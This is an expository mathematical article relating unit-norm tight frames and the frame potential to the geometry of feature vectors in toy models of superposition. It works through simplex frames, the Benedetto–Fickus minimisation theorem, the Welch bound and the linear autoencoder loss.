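# Frame potential and unit-norm tight frames in toy models of superposition

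## What are the toy model and the frames it is compared with?

In superposition, a neural network stores more features than it has dimensions to hold them. A toy model of superposition is a network that does this with artificial data and is small enough for a researcher to inspect every weight. When all the features are equally common and equally important, training often arranges their directions as regular figures, such as two opposite points on a line, an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. These figures are textbook examples of tight frames, which are studied in frame theory, the part of linear algebra that deals with spanning sets larger than a basis. Among unit vectors, tight frames are the exact solutions of a well-known minimisation problem. To judge whether training solves the same problem, we need to describe the model precisely and distinguish between several kinds of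 tight frame.

### The autoencoder

The model comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a report by researchers at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard. They use "feature" to mean roughly a property of the input, such as the presence of a curve in an image. A layer with m neurons turns each input into m numbers, or a point in m-dimensional space. Their working assumption is that each feature i has its own direction w_i in this space, and that an input containing the features in amounts x_1, ..., x_n produces the point x_1w_1 + ... + x_nw_n. Only m directions can be mutually perpendicular in m dimensions, so if n is larger than m, some directions must overlap. A reading along one of these directions then also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference.

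To study the effect in isolation, Elhage and colleagues generate the features themselves. Each entry x_i of the input is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise takes a value spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The density p = 1 − S is the probability that a given feature is active. An m-by-n matrix W, whose columns are the directions w_i, compresses the input to the hidden vector h = Wx. The transpose of the same matrix, a bias vector b and a ReLU (the function that replaces negative numbers with zero) then produce the reconstruction

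x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average of Σ I_i(x_i − x′_i)², where I_i is the importance of feature i. In the uniform case, the features are independent, all have the same sparsity, and every I_i equals 1. The main uniform experiment in "Toy Models of Superposition" has n = 400 features and m = 30 hidden dimensions. At a density of 0.05, an input has 20 active features on average.

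It helps to write out a single output:

x′_i = ReLU( ‖w_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j) x_j + b_i ).

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. Reconstructing every input perfectly would require each ‖w_i‖² to be 1 and each w_i·w_j to be 0 for i ≠ j, which is impossible when n > m. Sparsity makes interference rarer, and the ReLU removes some of what remains. Elhage and colleagues note that without the ReLU, the model never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions.

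The smallest example has two features in one dimension, with W = [1 −1] and no bias. The input (0.6, 0) gives h = 0.6, then (0.6, −0.6) before the ReLU and (0.6, 0) after it, so the reconstruction is exact. The input (0.6, 0.5) gives h = 0.1 and is reconstructed badly, as (0.1, 0). But both features are active together with probability only p², where p is the density, or one input in 400 at p = 0.05. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse the same arrangement for features that are either 0 or 1. The ReLU readout leaves p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance unexplained, about 5 per cent at p = 0.05, while the best linear readout leaves half unexplained at every density. They therefore define superposition as requiring both overlapping directions and a single decoder that recovers every feature to within a stated tolerance.

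### Gram matrix and frame operator

Two matrices summarise an arrangement of feature vectors. The Gram matrix G = WᵀW is the n-by-n table of inner products w_i·w_j, with the squared lengths on its diagonal. The model multiplies x by G. The frame operator F = WWᵀ is the m-by-m matrix Σ w_iw_iᵀ. For a unit vector v, vᵀFv equals Σ (w_i·v)², the total squared overlap of the features with v, so F measures how much the features cover each direction.

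G and F have the same non-zero eigenvalues and therefore the same trace, Σ‖w_i‖². *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) favours F for describing the geometry because renumbering the features permutes the rows and columns of G but leaves F unchanged. However, replacing w_i by −w_i also leaves F unchanged, since the two minus signs in w_iw_iᵀ cancel, even though it reverses the sign of every inner product between feature i and the others. These signs matter a great deal in a model with a ReLU.

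### Kinds of frame

In finite dimensions, a frame is a set of vectors that spans the space. A frame is tight if its frame operator is a multiple of the identity, F = A·I, where A is called the frame bound. Then Σ (w_i·v)² = A‖v‖² for every v, so the vectors cover all directions equally. The entries of F are the inner products of the rows of W, so you can easily check by hand whether W is tight by checking that its rows are mutually orthogonal and all have squared length A.

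A unit-norm tight frame is a tight frame whose vectors all have length 1. Its bound A is n/m, because the trace of F equals both mA and the sum of the n squared lengths, which is n. Therefore F = (n/m)·I. In an equal-norm tight frame, the vectors share a length ℓ that need not be 1, and the same argument gives F = (nℓ²/m)·I. A Parseval frame is a tight frame with F = I, and dividing every vector in a tight frame by √A produces one.

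Papers often switch between these normalisations, which can be confusing. *The equal norm Grassmannian* (2026) notes that the vectors of an equal-norm Parseval frame must have squared length m/n. For 400 vectors in 30 dimensions that is 0.075, whereas a feature represented in the toy model has a squared length of about 1. *A Short Course on Frame Theory* (2011) states as a theorem that a frame that is both unit-norm and Parseval must be an orthonormal basis, so no arrangement in superposition has both properties.

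An equiangular tight frame is a unit-norm tight frame in which |w_i·w_j| is the same for every pair. That value is √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))), the Welch bound, which is the lowest possible value of the largest overlap among n unit vectors. *Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames* (2015) gives a short proof that only equiangular tight frames reach this bound. For many choices of n and m, no such frame exists.

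An equiangular tight frame always exists for n = m + 1. This simplex frame consists of m + 1 unit vectors in m dimensions, with an inner product of −1/m between every two distinct vectors, and its frame operator is ((m + 1)/m)·I. In *k-Homogeneous Equiangular Tight Frames*, King (2025) calls this all-negative case a regular simplex and uses "simplex" to include versions with some vectors reversed. The all-negative case is of interest for a model with a ReLU because the ReLU sets negative values to zero.

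*An Information-Theoretic Principle for Optimal Quantum Encoding* (2026) gives a construction for every m ≥ 1. It takes the m + 1 coordinate vectors of an (m + 1)-dimensional space, subtracts from each its component along (1, 1, ..., 1), and rescales the results to length 1. Before rescaling, the squared lengths are m/(m + 1) and the inner products are −1/(m + 1), so after rescaling the inner products are −1/m. Elhage and colleagues reach the same figure by considering which direction of the input space a compressed model should discard if it must discard one. When the features are sparse and equally important, the natural choice is (1, 1, ..., 1), the direction in which all features are equally active, because sparse data almost never point that way.

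The tegum product combines two shapes by placing them in orthogonal subspaces, so W is block-diagonal in suitable coordinates and F = F₁ ⊕ F₂. Every inner product between a vector of one shape and a vector of the other is zero, so the two groups of features do not interfere with each other.

### The digon, the triangle and the tetrahedron

The first three simplex frames are small enough to write out in full. A digon, also called an antipodal pair, is two opposite vectors on a line:

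```
W = [ 1  −1 ]     G = [  1  −1 ]     F = [ 2 ]
                      [ −1   1 ]
```

Here F is the single number 1² + (−1)² = 2, which is n/m, and a one-by-one matrix is always a multiple of the identity. The triangle has three vectors in the plane at 120 degrees to one another:

```
W = [ 1   −1/2   −1/2 ]     G = [   1   −1/2  −1/2 ]     F = [ 3/2   0  ]
    [ 0   √3/2  −√3/2 ]         [ −1/2    1   −1/2 ]         [  0   3/2 ]
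                                [ −1/2  −1/2    1  ]
```

The first row of W has squared length 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2 and the second has 0 + 3/4 + 3/4 = 3/2. Their inner product is 0 − √3/4 + √3/4 = 0. The triangle is therefore a tight frame with bound 3/2.

The sums come out so neatly because of symmetry, as Vale and Waldron (2004) show in *The Vertices of the Platonic Solids are Tight Frames*. A rotation by 120 degrees permutes the three vectors, so it leaves F unchanged and carries any eigenvector of F to another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. An eigenvector and its rotated copy span the plane, so all directions share one eigenvalue and F is a multiple of the identity.

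*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the triangle to store colours, with one vector each for red, green and blue. The three vectors sum to zero, so adding equal amounts of all three colours does not move the stored point. A dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon (1, 2/3, 2/3) therefore land on the same point, and no decoder can tell them apart. The ambiguity disappears if at most two of the three colours may be present at once.

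For the tetrahedron, four alternating corners of a cube serve as the vectors:

```
W = 1/√3 × [ 1   1  −1  −1 ]     F = [ 4/3   0    0  ]
           [ 1  −1   1  −1 ]         [  0   4/3   0  ]
           [ 1  −1  −1   1 ]         [  0    0   4/3 ]

G = [   1   −1/3  −1/3  −1/3 ]
    [ −1/3    1   −1/3  −1/3 ]
    [ −1/3  −1/3    1   −1/3 ]
    [ −1/3  −1/3  −1/3    1  ]
```

Each row of W has squared length 4 × 1/3 = 4/3. Any two rows agree in sign in two places and disagree in the other two, so their inner product is zero.

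### Exact tightness in a trained matrix

Unit length, equal length and tightness are separate conditions, and the only implication among them is that unit length implies equal length. In an example from Ivanov and colleagues, five unit vectors form a tegum product of a triangle in the horizontal plane of three-dimensional space and a digon on the vertical axis. The frame operator is diagonal with entries 3/2, 3/2 and 2. Because these entries are unequal, the whole set is not tight, although each of its two parts is tight in its own subspace. Lengthening the triangle's vectors by a factor of 2/√3 raises 3/2 to 2 and makes the whole set tight, but the vectors then have unequal lengths.

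The toy model does not fix the lengths of its feature vectors at 1. Elhage and colleagues found that training a pentagon of features produces a slightly negative bias, which cuts off small positive interference. The vectors change length to compensate, so the corners of the pentagon lie off the unit circle. If all five vectors have the same length, they form an equal-norm tight frame but not a unit-norm one. Features that the model fails to learn have columns close to zero. These columns hardly affect F, but they must be left out of the comparison for the remaining columns to count as an equal-norm frame.

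A frame is exactly tight when the off-diagonal entries of its frame operator F are zero and the diagonal entries are equal. F has m(m + 1)/2 independent entries, so tightness requires m(m + 1)/2 − 1 equations to hold, or 464 for m = 30. Gradient descent stops at weights that satisfy these equations approximately at best, so a claim that a trained matrix is tight needs a tolerance. *Geometric Perspective on Concentration Phenomena in Frame Theory* (2026) gives a standard one. A frame is ε-nearly Parseval if every eigenvalue of F lies within ε of 1, and ε-nearly equal-norm if every squared length lies within a fraction ε of m/n. One can apply both tests to trained weights after dividing W by √A, where A is the average eigenvalue of F.

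Passing the tests does imply that an exact frame is nearby. *The Paulsen Problem Made Simple* (Hamilton and Moitra, 2018) proved that a frame with both properties lies within squared distance O(εm²) of an exact equal-norm Parseval frame, however many vectors it has. The squared lengths in a Parseval frame add up to m, so the bound is informative only when ε is small compared with 1/m. This requirement is mild in two or three dimensions but fairly strict in thirty. Ivanitskiy and colleagues are suitably careful and write only that the learned W resembles an equiangular tight frame in certain cases.

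The comparison involves minimising the frame potential, which is the sum of (w_i·w_j)² over all ordered pairs, including i = j, and equals the trace of F². *Finite normalized tight frames* (Benedetto and Fickus, 2003) showed that among sets of n unit vectors in m dimensions, with n at least m, the minimisers are exactly the unit-norm tight frames. The triangle is one of them, with a frame potential of 9/2. Reversing one of its three vectors leaves F unchanged, so the new set is also a minimiser. But two of the three inner products become +1/2, and a ReLU with no bias to offset this positive interference lets it through. The two arrangements therefore have different reconstruction errors in the toy model despite having the same frame potential. This leaves open whether training minimises the frame potential or another quantity that only sometimes agrees with it.

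## Why are unit-norm tight frames exactly the minimisers of the frame potential?

For unit vectors, the eigenvalues of the frame operator F have a fixed sum, and the frame potential is the sum of their squares. Numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal, and F has equal eigenvalues exactly when the vectors form a tight frame. The global minimisers are therefore exactly the unit-norm tight frames. It takes more work to show that there are no other local minima, and to see how many different arrangements attain the minimum.

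### A force between vectors

Fickus and Benedetto arrived at the frame potential through an analogy with electric charges. Equal charges on a sphere push each other apart until they reach a well-spread arrangement. The Coulomb force on a charge at a from a charge at b is proportional to (a − b)/‖a − b‖³, which is always a repulsion. In its place they put the frame force, which for unit vectors a and b is

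FF(a, b) = (a·b)(a − b).

The factor a·b in the frame force changes sign at a right angle, so vectors at an acute angle repel each other, vectors at an obtuse angle attract each other, and perpendicular vectors exert no force on each other. Two unit vectors on a circle therefore end up perpendicular, whereas two like charges would end up at opposite points. Opposite vectors are also in equilibrium under the frame force, but this equilibrium is unstable, and a small disturbance sends them towards a right angle.

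Waldron (2017), in *An Introduction to Finite Tight Frames*, derives the energy that belongs to this force. For unit vectors, a·b = 1 − ‖a − b‖²/2, so the strength of the force depends only on the distance between a and b, as it does for Coulomb's force. Integrating over distance gives each pair an energy of ½((a·b)² − 1). Adding up the pairs and dropping the constants leaves the frame potential:

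FP(W) = Σ_i Σ_j (w_i·w_j)².

The frame potential is the sum of the squared entries of the Gram matrix G, so it equals the trace of G² and the trace of F². Because of the square, an inner product of −1/2 adds as much to it as one of +1/2.

### The lower bound

Let n be at least m, and let λ_1, ..., λ_m be the eigenvalues of F. They are non-negative, and their sum is the trace of F, which is n for unit vectors. The frame potential is the trace of F², or Σλ_k². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to (λ_1, ..., λ_m) and (1, ..., 1), gives

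n² = (Σ λ_k)² ≤ m Σ λ_k² = m · FP(W).

So FP(W) ≥ n²/m. Equality holds only if all the eigenvalues are the same, in which case each is n/m and the vectors form a unit-norm tight frame.

Mixon, Needham and colleagues (2021), in *Three proofs of the Benedetto-Fickus theorem*, get the same bound by expanding a square:

‖F − (n/m)·I‖² = FP(W) − n²/m,

where the norm on the left is the root of the sum of squared entries. The identity is handy because it gives the excess over the bound a meaning: it is the squared distance between F and the frame operator of a tight frame. For the triangle and perpendicular digon of the previous section, F has diagonal entries 3/2, 3/2 and 2, so the potential is 9/4 + 9/4 + 4 = 8.5. The bound is 25/3, or about 8.33, and the excess of 1/6 is indeed (3/2 − 5/3)² + (3/2 − 5/3)² + (2 − 5/3)².

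When n is at most m, a simpler bound gives the minimum. The n terms with i = j each contribute 1, so FP(W) ≥ n, with equality exactly when the vectors are orthonormal. The two bounds agree at n = m. Some overlap is unavoidable only when n > m, the case of superposition.

The number n²/m is the minimum only if some set of n unit vectors reaches it. *A short proof for the characterisation of tight frames* (Ambrus, 2014) proves that, for n ≥ m, every symmetric m-by-m matrix with non-negative eigenvalues and trace n is the frame operator of some set of n unit vectors. The matrix (n/m)·I meets these conditions, so some set has it as its frame operator and reaches n²/m.

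### Equilibria are unions of tight blocks

Gradient descent can stop at any arrangement where no small movement changes the potential to first order, so we need to know all of these critical points as well as the minimisers. Suppose that w_i turns by a small angle towards a perpendicular unit vector u while the other vectors stay still. The potential then changes at the rate 4u·(Fw_i), as Ambrus calculates. This is zero for every such u exactly when Fw_i has no component perpendicular to w_i. The condition for a critical point is therefore

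F w_i = λ_i w_i for every i.

Each feature vector w_i is an eigenvector of the frame operator, with eigenvalue λ_i. Taking the inner product of the eigenvalue equation with w_i gives λ_i = Σ_j (w_i·w_j)². The term with j = i is 1, so λ_i is at least 1, and the excess over 1 measures how much the other vectors overlap with w_i.

F is symmetric, so its eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, and we can sort the vectors by eigenvalue into mutually orthogonal groups. Consider a group of n_k vectors with eigenvalue λ_k that spans m_k dimensions. The other groups contribute nothing to F on this subspace, so the group's own frame operator there is λ_k times the identity. Comparing traces gives λ_k = n_k/m_k. Each group is therefore a tight block, meaning a tight frame of its own subspace that is orthogonal to the other groups. Conversely, any union of mutually orthogonal tight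 blocks satisfies the condition. The potential of the union is the sum of the blocks' potentials, Σ n_k²/m_k.

This makes it easy to list every value that the potential can take at a critical point. Five unit vectors in three dimensions have eight:

| Tight blocks | Frame potential |
|---|---|
| 5 vectors in 3 dimensions | 25/3 ≈ 8.33 |
| 3 in a plane, 2 on a line | 8.5 |
| 4 in a plane, 1 on a line | 9 |
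| 2 in a plane, 3 on a line | 11 |
| 5 in a plane | 12.5 |
| 3 on a line, 2 on another line | 13 |
| 4 on a line, 1 on another line | 17 |
| 5 on a line | 25 |

The second entry, the triangle with a digon, is an equilibrium whose frame potential is only 2 per cent above the minimum, so a trained matrix with this shape could be mistaken for a minimiser.

### Why there are no bad local minima

Fickus and Benedetto's main theorem is that every local minimiser of the frame potential is a global minimiser. Of the eight entries in the table, only the first is a local minimum. From each of the other seven, some small movement lowers the potential.

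Convexity alone does not rule out local minima of the frame potential that are not global. The trace of F² is a convex function of the frame operator F, and the possible frame operators form a convex set, so every local minimum would be global if we could vary F directly. But we can only move the vectors, and Ambrus points out that a small change in F may require a large change in them. For example, the two coordinate vectors of the plane have the identity as their frame operator. To change it to diag(1 + ε, 1 − ε), both vectors have to turn through about 45 degrees, however small ε > 0 is, because the only pairs of unit vectors with that frame operator lie at nearly 45 degrees to the axes.

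Mixon and colleagues give three ways around the difficulty. The one closest to the original proof works with second derivatives and gives an explicit way to decrease the frame potential from every bad critical point.

1. Take a critical point that is not a minimiser, and let α be the largest eigenvalue of F. In the superposed case, the average eigenvalue is n/m > 1, so α is greater than 1.
2. The tight block with eigenvalue α has α times as many vectors as dimensions. Its vectors are therefore linearly dependent, and there are coefficients c_i, not all zero, with Σ c_iw_i = 0.
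3. F has at least one other eigenvalue β < α. Choose a unit eigenvector u for it, which is perpendicular to the whole block.
4. Turn each w_i in the block towards u by the small angle c_iδ.

To first order, F changes by δ Σ c_i(w_iuᵀ + uw_iᵀ), which is zero because Σ c_iw_i = 0. Such c_i, not all zero, always exist because the vectors in the overcrowded block are linearly dependent. The second-order change moves a little coverage from directions with eigenvalue α to a direction with eigenvalue β, which lowers the potential by 2δ²(α − β) Σ c_i².

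The triangle with a digon shows the movement at work. The digon is the more crowded block, with α = 2 against β = 3/2, and its two vectors add up to zero, so c = (1, 1). Let both of them tip by an angle δ towards one vector of the triangle, so that the digon bends. Writing s for sin²δ, the eigenvalues of F become 2(1 − s), 3/2 + 2s and 3/2, and the potential is

8.5 − 2s + 8s².

The frame potential falls as soon as the digon starts to bend, and reaches 8.375 at s = 1/8, when each of the digon's vectors has tipped by about 21 degrees. It can reach 25/3 only if the triangle deforms too. If a toy model trained to a flat triangle and a straight digon and stayed there, the frame potential could not explain why it stayed.

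The argument also proves that unit-norm tight frames exist whenever n ≥ m. The potential is continuous and the sets of n unit vectors form a closed and bounded space, so the potential attains a minimum. By the theorem, any set that attains it is a tight frame. Fickus and Benedetto proved existence this way, without constructing any frames.

Even though every bad critical point has a downhill direction, a descent path could still run straight into one. Mixon and colleagues address this with gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For n > m, they prove that the flow converges to a unit-norm tight frame whenever the starting vectors are "full spark", meaning that every m of them are linearly independent. Randomly drawn vectors have this property with probability 1. Some such condition is necessary. If three vectors start in the horizontal plane and two on the vertical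 axis, the forces keep each group there, so the five vectors never form a tight frame. *Fusion Frame Homotopy and Tightening Fusion Frames by Gradient Descent* (2022) extends the theorem to *fusion frames*, which use subspaces in place of single vectors, and concludes that gradient descent can always reach a tight fusion frame in a space that contains one.

Unusually, every local minimum of the frame potential is also global. Mixon and colleagues contrast this with the Thomson problem of finding the lowest-energy arrangement of Coulomb charges on a sphere, which appears to have exponentially many local minima that are not global.

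### Vectors of unequal length

The feature vectors of a trained model do not all have length exactly 1. The lower bound survives this with one change. The trace of F is now Σ‖w_i‖² instead of n, and the Cauchy–Schwarz argument gives

FP(W) ≥ (Σ‖w_i‖²)²/m,

with equality exactly when the vectors form a tight frame. Waldron divides the potential by (Σ‖w_i‖²)² to get a normalised frame potential. It lies between 1/m, for a tight frame, and 1, for vectors that all lie on one line, and rescaling W does not affect it. For a trained W with 30 hidden dimensions, one would compare it with 1/30.

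If each vector has its own prescribed length, however, a tight frame may not exist. In a tight frame with bound A, every vector satisfies A‖w_i‖² = Σ_j (w_i·w_j)² ≥ ‖w_i‖⁴, so no squared length can exceed A, which is the sum of the squared lengths divided by m. In *Physical laws governing finite tight frames*, Casazza and Fickus (2003) obtained an inequality for all finite tight frames from the analogy with Coulomb's law, and classified the arrangements that come closest to tightness when the lengths are prescribed.

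*Minimization of convex functionals over frame operators* (Massey and Ruiz, 2007) describes these arrangements explicitly. Each vector that is too long for tightness is perpendicular to all the others, and the rest form a tight frame for the remaining subspace. If the squared lengths are a_1 ≥ a_2 ≥ ..., the vectors that are too long are the first r, where r is the largest j < m for which (m − j)a_j is greater than the sum of all later squared lengths, or zero if there is no such j. For example, three vectors in the plane with squared lengths 4, 1 and 1 cannot form a tight frame, because 4 > 1 + 1. The best arrangement puts the longest vector on one axis and both short vectors on the perpendicular axis. The potential is then 4² + 2² = 20, while a tight frame with the same total squared length would have 18.

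Massey and Ruiz also show that the global minimisers stay the same if we replace Σλ_k² with Σf(λ_k) for any non-decreasing, strictly convex function f, such as the cube. They had only partial results for local minimisers among the vectors themselves, but *Frame completions with prescribed norms* (2016) reports that later work showed that, for prescribed lengths, a local minimiser of one strictly convex potential is a global minimiser of every convex one. A tight arrangement in a trained network is therefore weaker evidence that training minimised the frame potential, because we would expect the same arrangement if training minimised any of many other functions of F.

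### Many arrangements share the minimum

Tightness fixes the frame operator F, but many different matrices W have the same F. For example, the four vectors can be two orthonormal bases of the plane, with the second rotated by any angle relative to the first. Each basis contributes the identity to F, so F = 2·I and the potential is 8 = 4²/2, the minimum for four unit vectors in the plane.

The arrangements in this family all have a frame potential of 8, but they store features very differently. At a relative angle of zero, the bases coincide and two pairs of features share the same direction, so no decoder can tell the members of a pair apart. At 45 degrees, the four vectors lie on evenly spaced lines. At 180 degrees, they are the corners of a square, or two digons at right angles. Rotating one basis takes us continuously from the first arrangement to the square without changing the potential.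 This equality depends on the exponent 2 and generally disappears under the p-frame potential, which Chen, Hardin and Saff (2020) mention and which uses |w_i·w_j|^p in place of the square.

A short calculation shows that there are no other minimisers with four vectors in the plane, apart from sign changes. If w_i points at an angle θ_i, then (w_i·w_j)² = cos²(θ_i − θ_j) = ½ + ½cos(2θ_i − 2θ_j). Summing over all pairs gives

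FP(W) = n²/2 + ½‖Σ_i (cos 2θ_i, sin 2θ_i)‖².

Unit vectors in the plane form a tight frame exactly when doubling their angles gives vectors that sum to zero. Four unit vectors that sum to zero form the sides of a rhombus, so they consist of two opposite pairs. If two vectors are opposite after their angles are doubled, the original vectors are perpendicular, so a tight frame of four unit vectors consists of two orthonormal bases.

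The freedom grows quickly with n and m. A set of n unit vectors has n(m − 1) free parameters. Tightness imposes m(m + 1)/2 − 1 equations, and rotations of the whole space, which change nothing of interest, account for another m(m − 1)/2 parameters. If the equations are independent, this leaves

(m − 1)(n − m − 1)

ways to vary a unit-norm tight frame. That is 1 for four vectors in the plane, as we have just seen, and 10,701 for 400 vectors in 30 dimensions. Minimising the frame potential therefore says very little about where any particular feature goes.

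Changing the sign of any vector also leaves F unchanged, so each minimiser belongs to a family of 2ⁿ sign patterns. These patterns can have different vector sums. The three vectors of the triangle sum to zero, but after reversing one of them the sum has length 2. Waldron shows that distinct unit vectors that form a tight frame and sum to zero are a spherical 2-design, which means that every polynomial of degree at most 2 has the same average over these vectors as over the whole sphere. The frame potential tests only the part of this property that concerns squares and products of coordinates, not the sum of the vectors.

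### One more vector than dimensions

For n = m + 1 the count of free parameters is zero, which suggests that the minimiser is unique up to rotations and signs. This can be proved directly.

Let m + 1 unit vectors form a tight frame. Then F has the eigenvalue n/m in all m dimensions. The Gram matrix G has the same non-zero eigenvalues, and since it is an n-by-n matrix with n = m + 1, it has a single further eigenvalue, which is zero. Let v be a unit eigenvector for the eigenvalue zero. Then

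G = (n/m)(I − vvᵀ).

The diagonal entries of G are the squared lengths, so 1 = (n/m)(1 − v_i²) for every i. Hence v_i² = 1 − m/n = 1/n, and every entry of v is 1/√n or −1/√n. The off-diagonal entries, −(n/m)v_iv_j, are therefore −1/m or 1/m. Replacing w_i with −w_i wherever v_i is negative makes all the entries of v positive, so every inner product becomes −1/m and the vectors form a simplex frame.

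So if a model stores three features of unit length in a plane, or four in three-dimensional space, and the arrangement is tight, it must be the triangle or the tetrahedron up to reversals. But the proof uses equal lengths in an essential way. Without them, v can be any unit vector, and A(I − vvᵀ) is the Gram matrix of a tight frame with squared lengths A(1 − v_i²). For example, v = (1/√2, 1/2, 1/2) and A = 4 give

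```
W = [ √2   −1   −1 ]     F = [ 4   0 ]
    [  0   √2  −√2 ]         [ 0   4 ]
```

The squared lengths are 2, 3 and 3, and the angles between the vectors are about 125, 125 and 109 degrees. The frame is tight, but the vectors do not form an equilateral triangle. In the extreme case v = (1, 0, 0), the first vector has length zero and the other two are perpendicular, which would describe a model that ignores one feature and stores two without interference. So even for m + 1 features, showing that a model has found a simplex frame requires checking the vectors' lengths as well as tightness.

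### The Welch bound

The lower bound on the frame potential is also a bound on average interference. For unit vectors, n of the terms in the potential are the squared lengths, which contribute 1 each. Subtracting them from n²/m and dividing by the n(n − 1) remaining ordered pairs gives

average of (w_i·w_j)² over i ≠ j ≥ (n − m)/(m(n − 1)).

This is the mean-square form of the Welch bound, and equality holds exactly for unit-norm tight frames. The largest squared inner product is at least the average, so taking the square root gives the maximum form, the previous section's bound on the largest overlap. Equality in the maximum form requires equal angles as well as tightness, because the average must be at its minimum and all the squared inner products must be equal.

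Four vectors in the plane can attain the mean-square bound but not the maximum bound. The mean-square bound is 1/3, and every pair of orthonormal bases attains it. The maximum bound is √(1/3), or about 0.58. Attaining it would require a tight arrangement with equal overlaps, but every tight arrangement of four vectors contains perpendicular pairs, so its overlaps cannot all be equal. The square and evenly spaced lines have the same average squared overlap, but the largest overlap is 1 for the square and about 0.71 for the lines. For 400 features in 30 dimensions, the mean-square bound is about 0.031, or a typical overlap of 0.18. A tight frame achieves this average, but it may do so with many small overlaps or a few very large ones.

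A separate decoder would not lower this floor for a linear readout. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) covers any n-by-m decoder matrix R in place of Wᵀ, provided the diagonal entries of M = RW are 1, so that each feature comes through at full strength. M has rank at most m and trace n, which is enough to prove that its off-diagonal entries satisfy the same mean-square bound. For unit vectors and the toy model's choice R = Wᵀ, equality again holds exactly for unit-norm tight frames.

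The requirement on the diagonal is essential, as Borobia and colleagues show with the triangle, whose overlaps all have size 1/2. If the decoder multiplies its three outputs by 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20, the largest off-diagonal entry drops to 1/20, which appears to be far below the bound. But the signals shrink by the same factors, and scaling them back up to full strength returns the interference to 1/2. The frame potential has the same problem if the lengths are free, since W = 0 makes it zero. It can describe what training does only if some other part of the toy model's loss keeps the feature vectors from shrinking.

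## When does the toy model's loss reduce to the frame potential?

The toy model's loss reduces to the frame potential, up to constants, if we remove the ReLU, set the bias to its best value and fix the length of every feature vector at 1. Training under these conditions would favour unit-norm tight frames. But the toy model lets the lengths vary. The linear loss then still favours tight frames, many of which involve no superposition.

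### The linear loss

Without the ReLU the reconstruction is x′ = Gx + b, and the error is (I − G)x − b. Let μ be the vector of average feature values, each of which is p/2. The average squared error is smallest when b is the mean of (I − G)x, so the best bias is b = (I − G)μ and the remaining error is (I − G)(x − μ). The features are independent and share a variance σ², so the average squared error is

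L = σ²‖I − G‖² = σ²(n − 2‖W‖² + FP(W)),

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared lengths. The three terms are the traces of I, −2G and G². The variance is the mean square p/3 minus the squared mean p²/4, so σ² = p/3 − p²/4, or about 0.016 at p = 0.05.

The term −2‖W‖² keeps the feature vectors from shrinking to zero. It is quadratic in the vectors' lengths, while the frame potential is quartic, so lengthening very short vectors always lowers the loss.

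The density affects only σ² and the bias, so the best W is the same at every density. Elhage and colleagues also report that a well-optimised linear model's solution does not depend on sparsity. The derivation uses only the features' means and covariances, so it holds for any distribution in which the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

Separating the diagonal entries of I − G from the rest gives

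L = σ²[ Σ_i (1 − ‖w_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} (w_i·w_j)² ].

For equal importances, this is the formula that Elhage and colleagues use to explain the linear model. They call the first sum "feature benefit", because it falls as a feature's length approaches 1, and the second "interference". They adapted the formula from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), which studies linear networks with separate encoder and decoder matrices. Its energy function has a term (s − a·b)² for each mode of the input–output correlation, where s is the mode's strength and a and b are its weight vectors in the two layers. It also has a term (a·b)² for each pairing of one mode's encoder vector with another mode's decoder vector. Setting a = b = w_i and s = 1 for each mode i gives the formula above, apart from a constant factor.

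Elhage and colleagues state their version for Gaussian inputs and a model without a bias. The derivation above shows that it is also exact for sparse, non-negative features if the bias takes its best value.

### Lengths fixed at 1

If every feature vector has length 1, then ‖W‖² = n and the loss is

L = σ²(FP(W) − n).

Minimising the loss is now equivalent to minimising the frame potential. For n ≥ m, the optima are exactly the unit-norm tight frames, and their loss is σ²(n²/m − n). Shi and colleagues state the same bound for a linear readout that reuses the encoder's weights. The previous section's theorem also applies, so every local minimum of this constrained loss is global.

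This loss is surprisingly high. For 400 features in 30 dimensions, it is about 4,933σ², while a model with W = 0, which outputs the average value of every feature, has a loss of 400σ². A unit-norm tight frame does worse than the W = 0 model whenever n > 2m. Every output picks up interference from many other features, and a linear model cannot remove it.

We can also let the model choose how many features to store, as long as each has length 1 or 0. Suppose it stores k ≥ m features as a unit-norm tight frame and drops the rest. Then ‖W‖² = k and the frame potential is k²/m, so

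L = σ²( n − m + (k − m)²/m ).

The loss is lowest at k = m, where the model stores m perpendicular features without superposition. Each feature beyond m raises the loss. At k = 2m, for example when the model stores m perpendicular digons, the loss is nσ², the same as for storing nothing.

### Lengths free

Now let the lengths vary. If λ_1, ..., λ_m are the eigenvalues of F, then ‖W‖² = Σλ_k and FP(W) = Σλ_k². Completing the square gives

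L = σ²( n − m + Σ_k (1 − λ_k)² ) = σ²( n − m + ‖I − F‖² ).

The loss reaches its minimum, σ²(n − m), if and only if F = I, so the optima are exactly the Parseval frames.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, obtain an equivalent bound as the baseline for their results on non-linear activations. Their features are distributed symmetrically around zero, so their model needs no bias. Training lowers the loss below that of W = 0 by an amount proportional to tr(2A − A²), where A = WᵀW is the Gram matrix. Each eigenvalue λ of A contributes 2λ − λ², which is at most 1, and at most d eigenvalues are non-zero, where d is the number of hidden dimensions, so tr(2A − A²) ≤ d. A model that stores d perpendicular features of length 1 and drops the others already reaches this bound.

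This model's frame is Parseval, since its feature vectors are an orthonormal basis together with n − m zero vectors. Scaling a unit-norm tight frame by √(m/n) also produces a Parseval frame, with all n features in superposition. Both frames have the loss σ²(n − m), so the linear model can reach the same loss with or without superposition.

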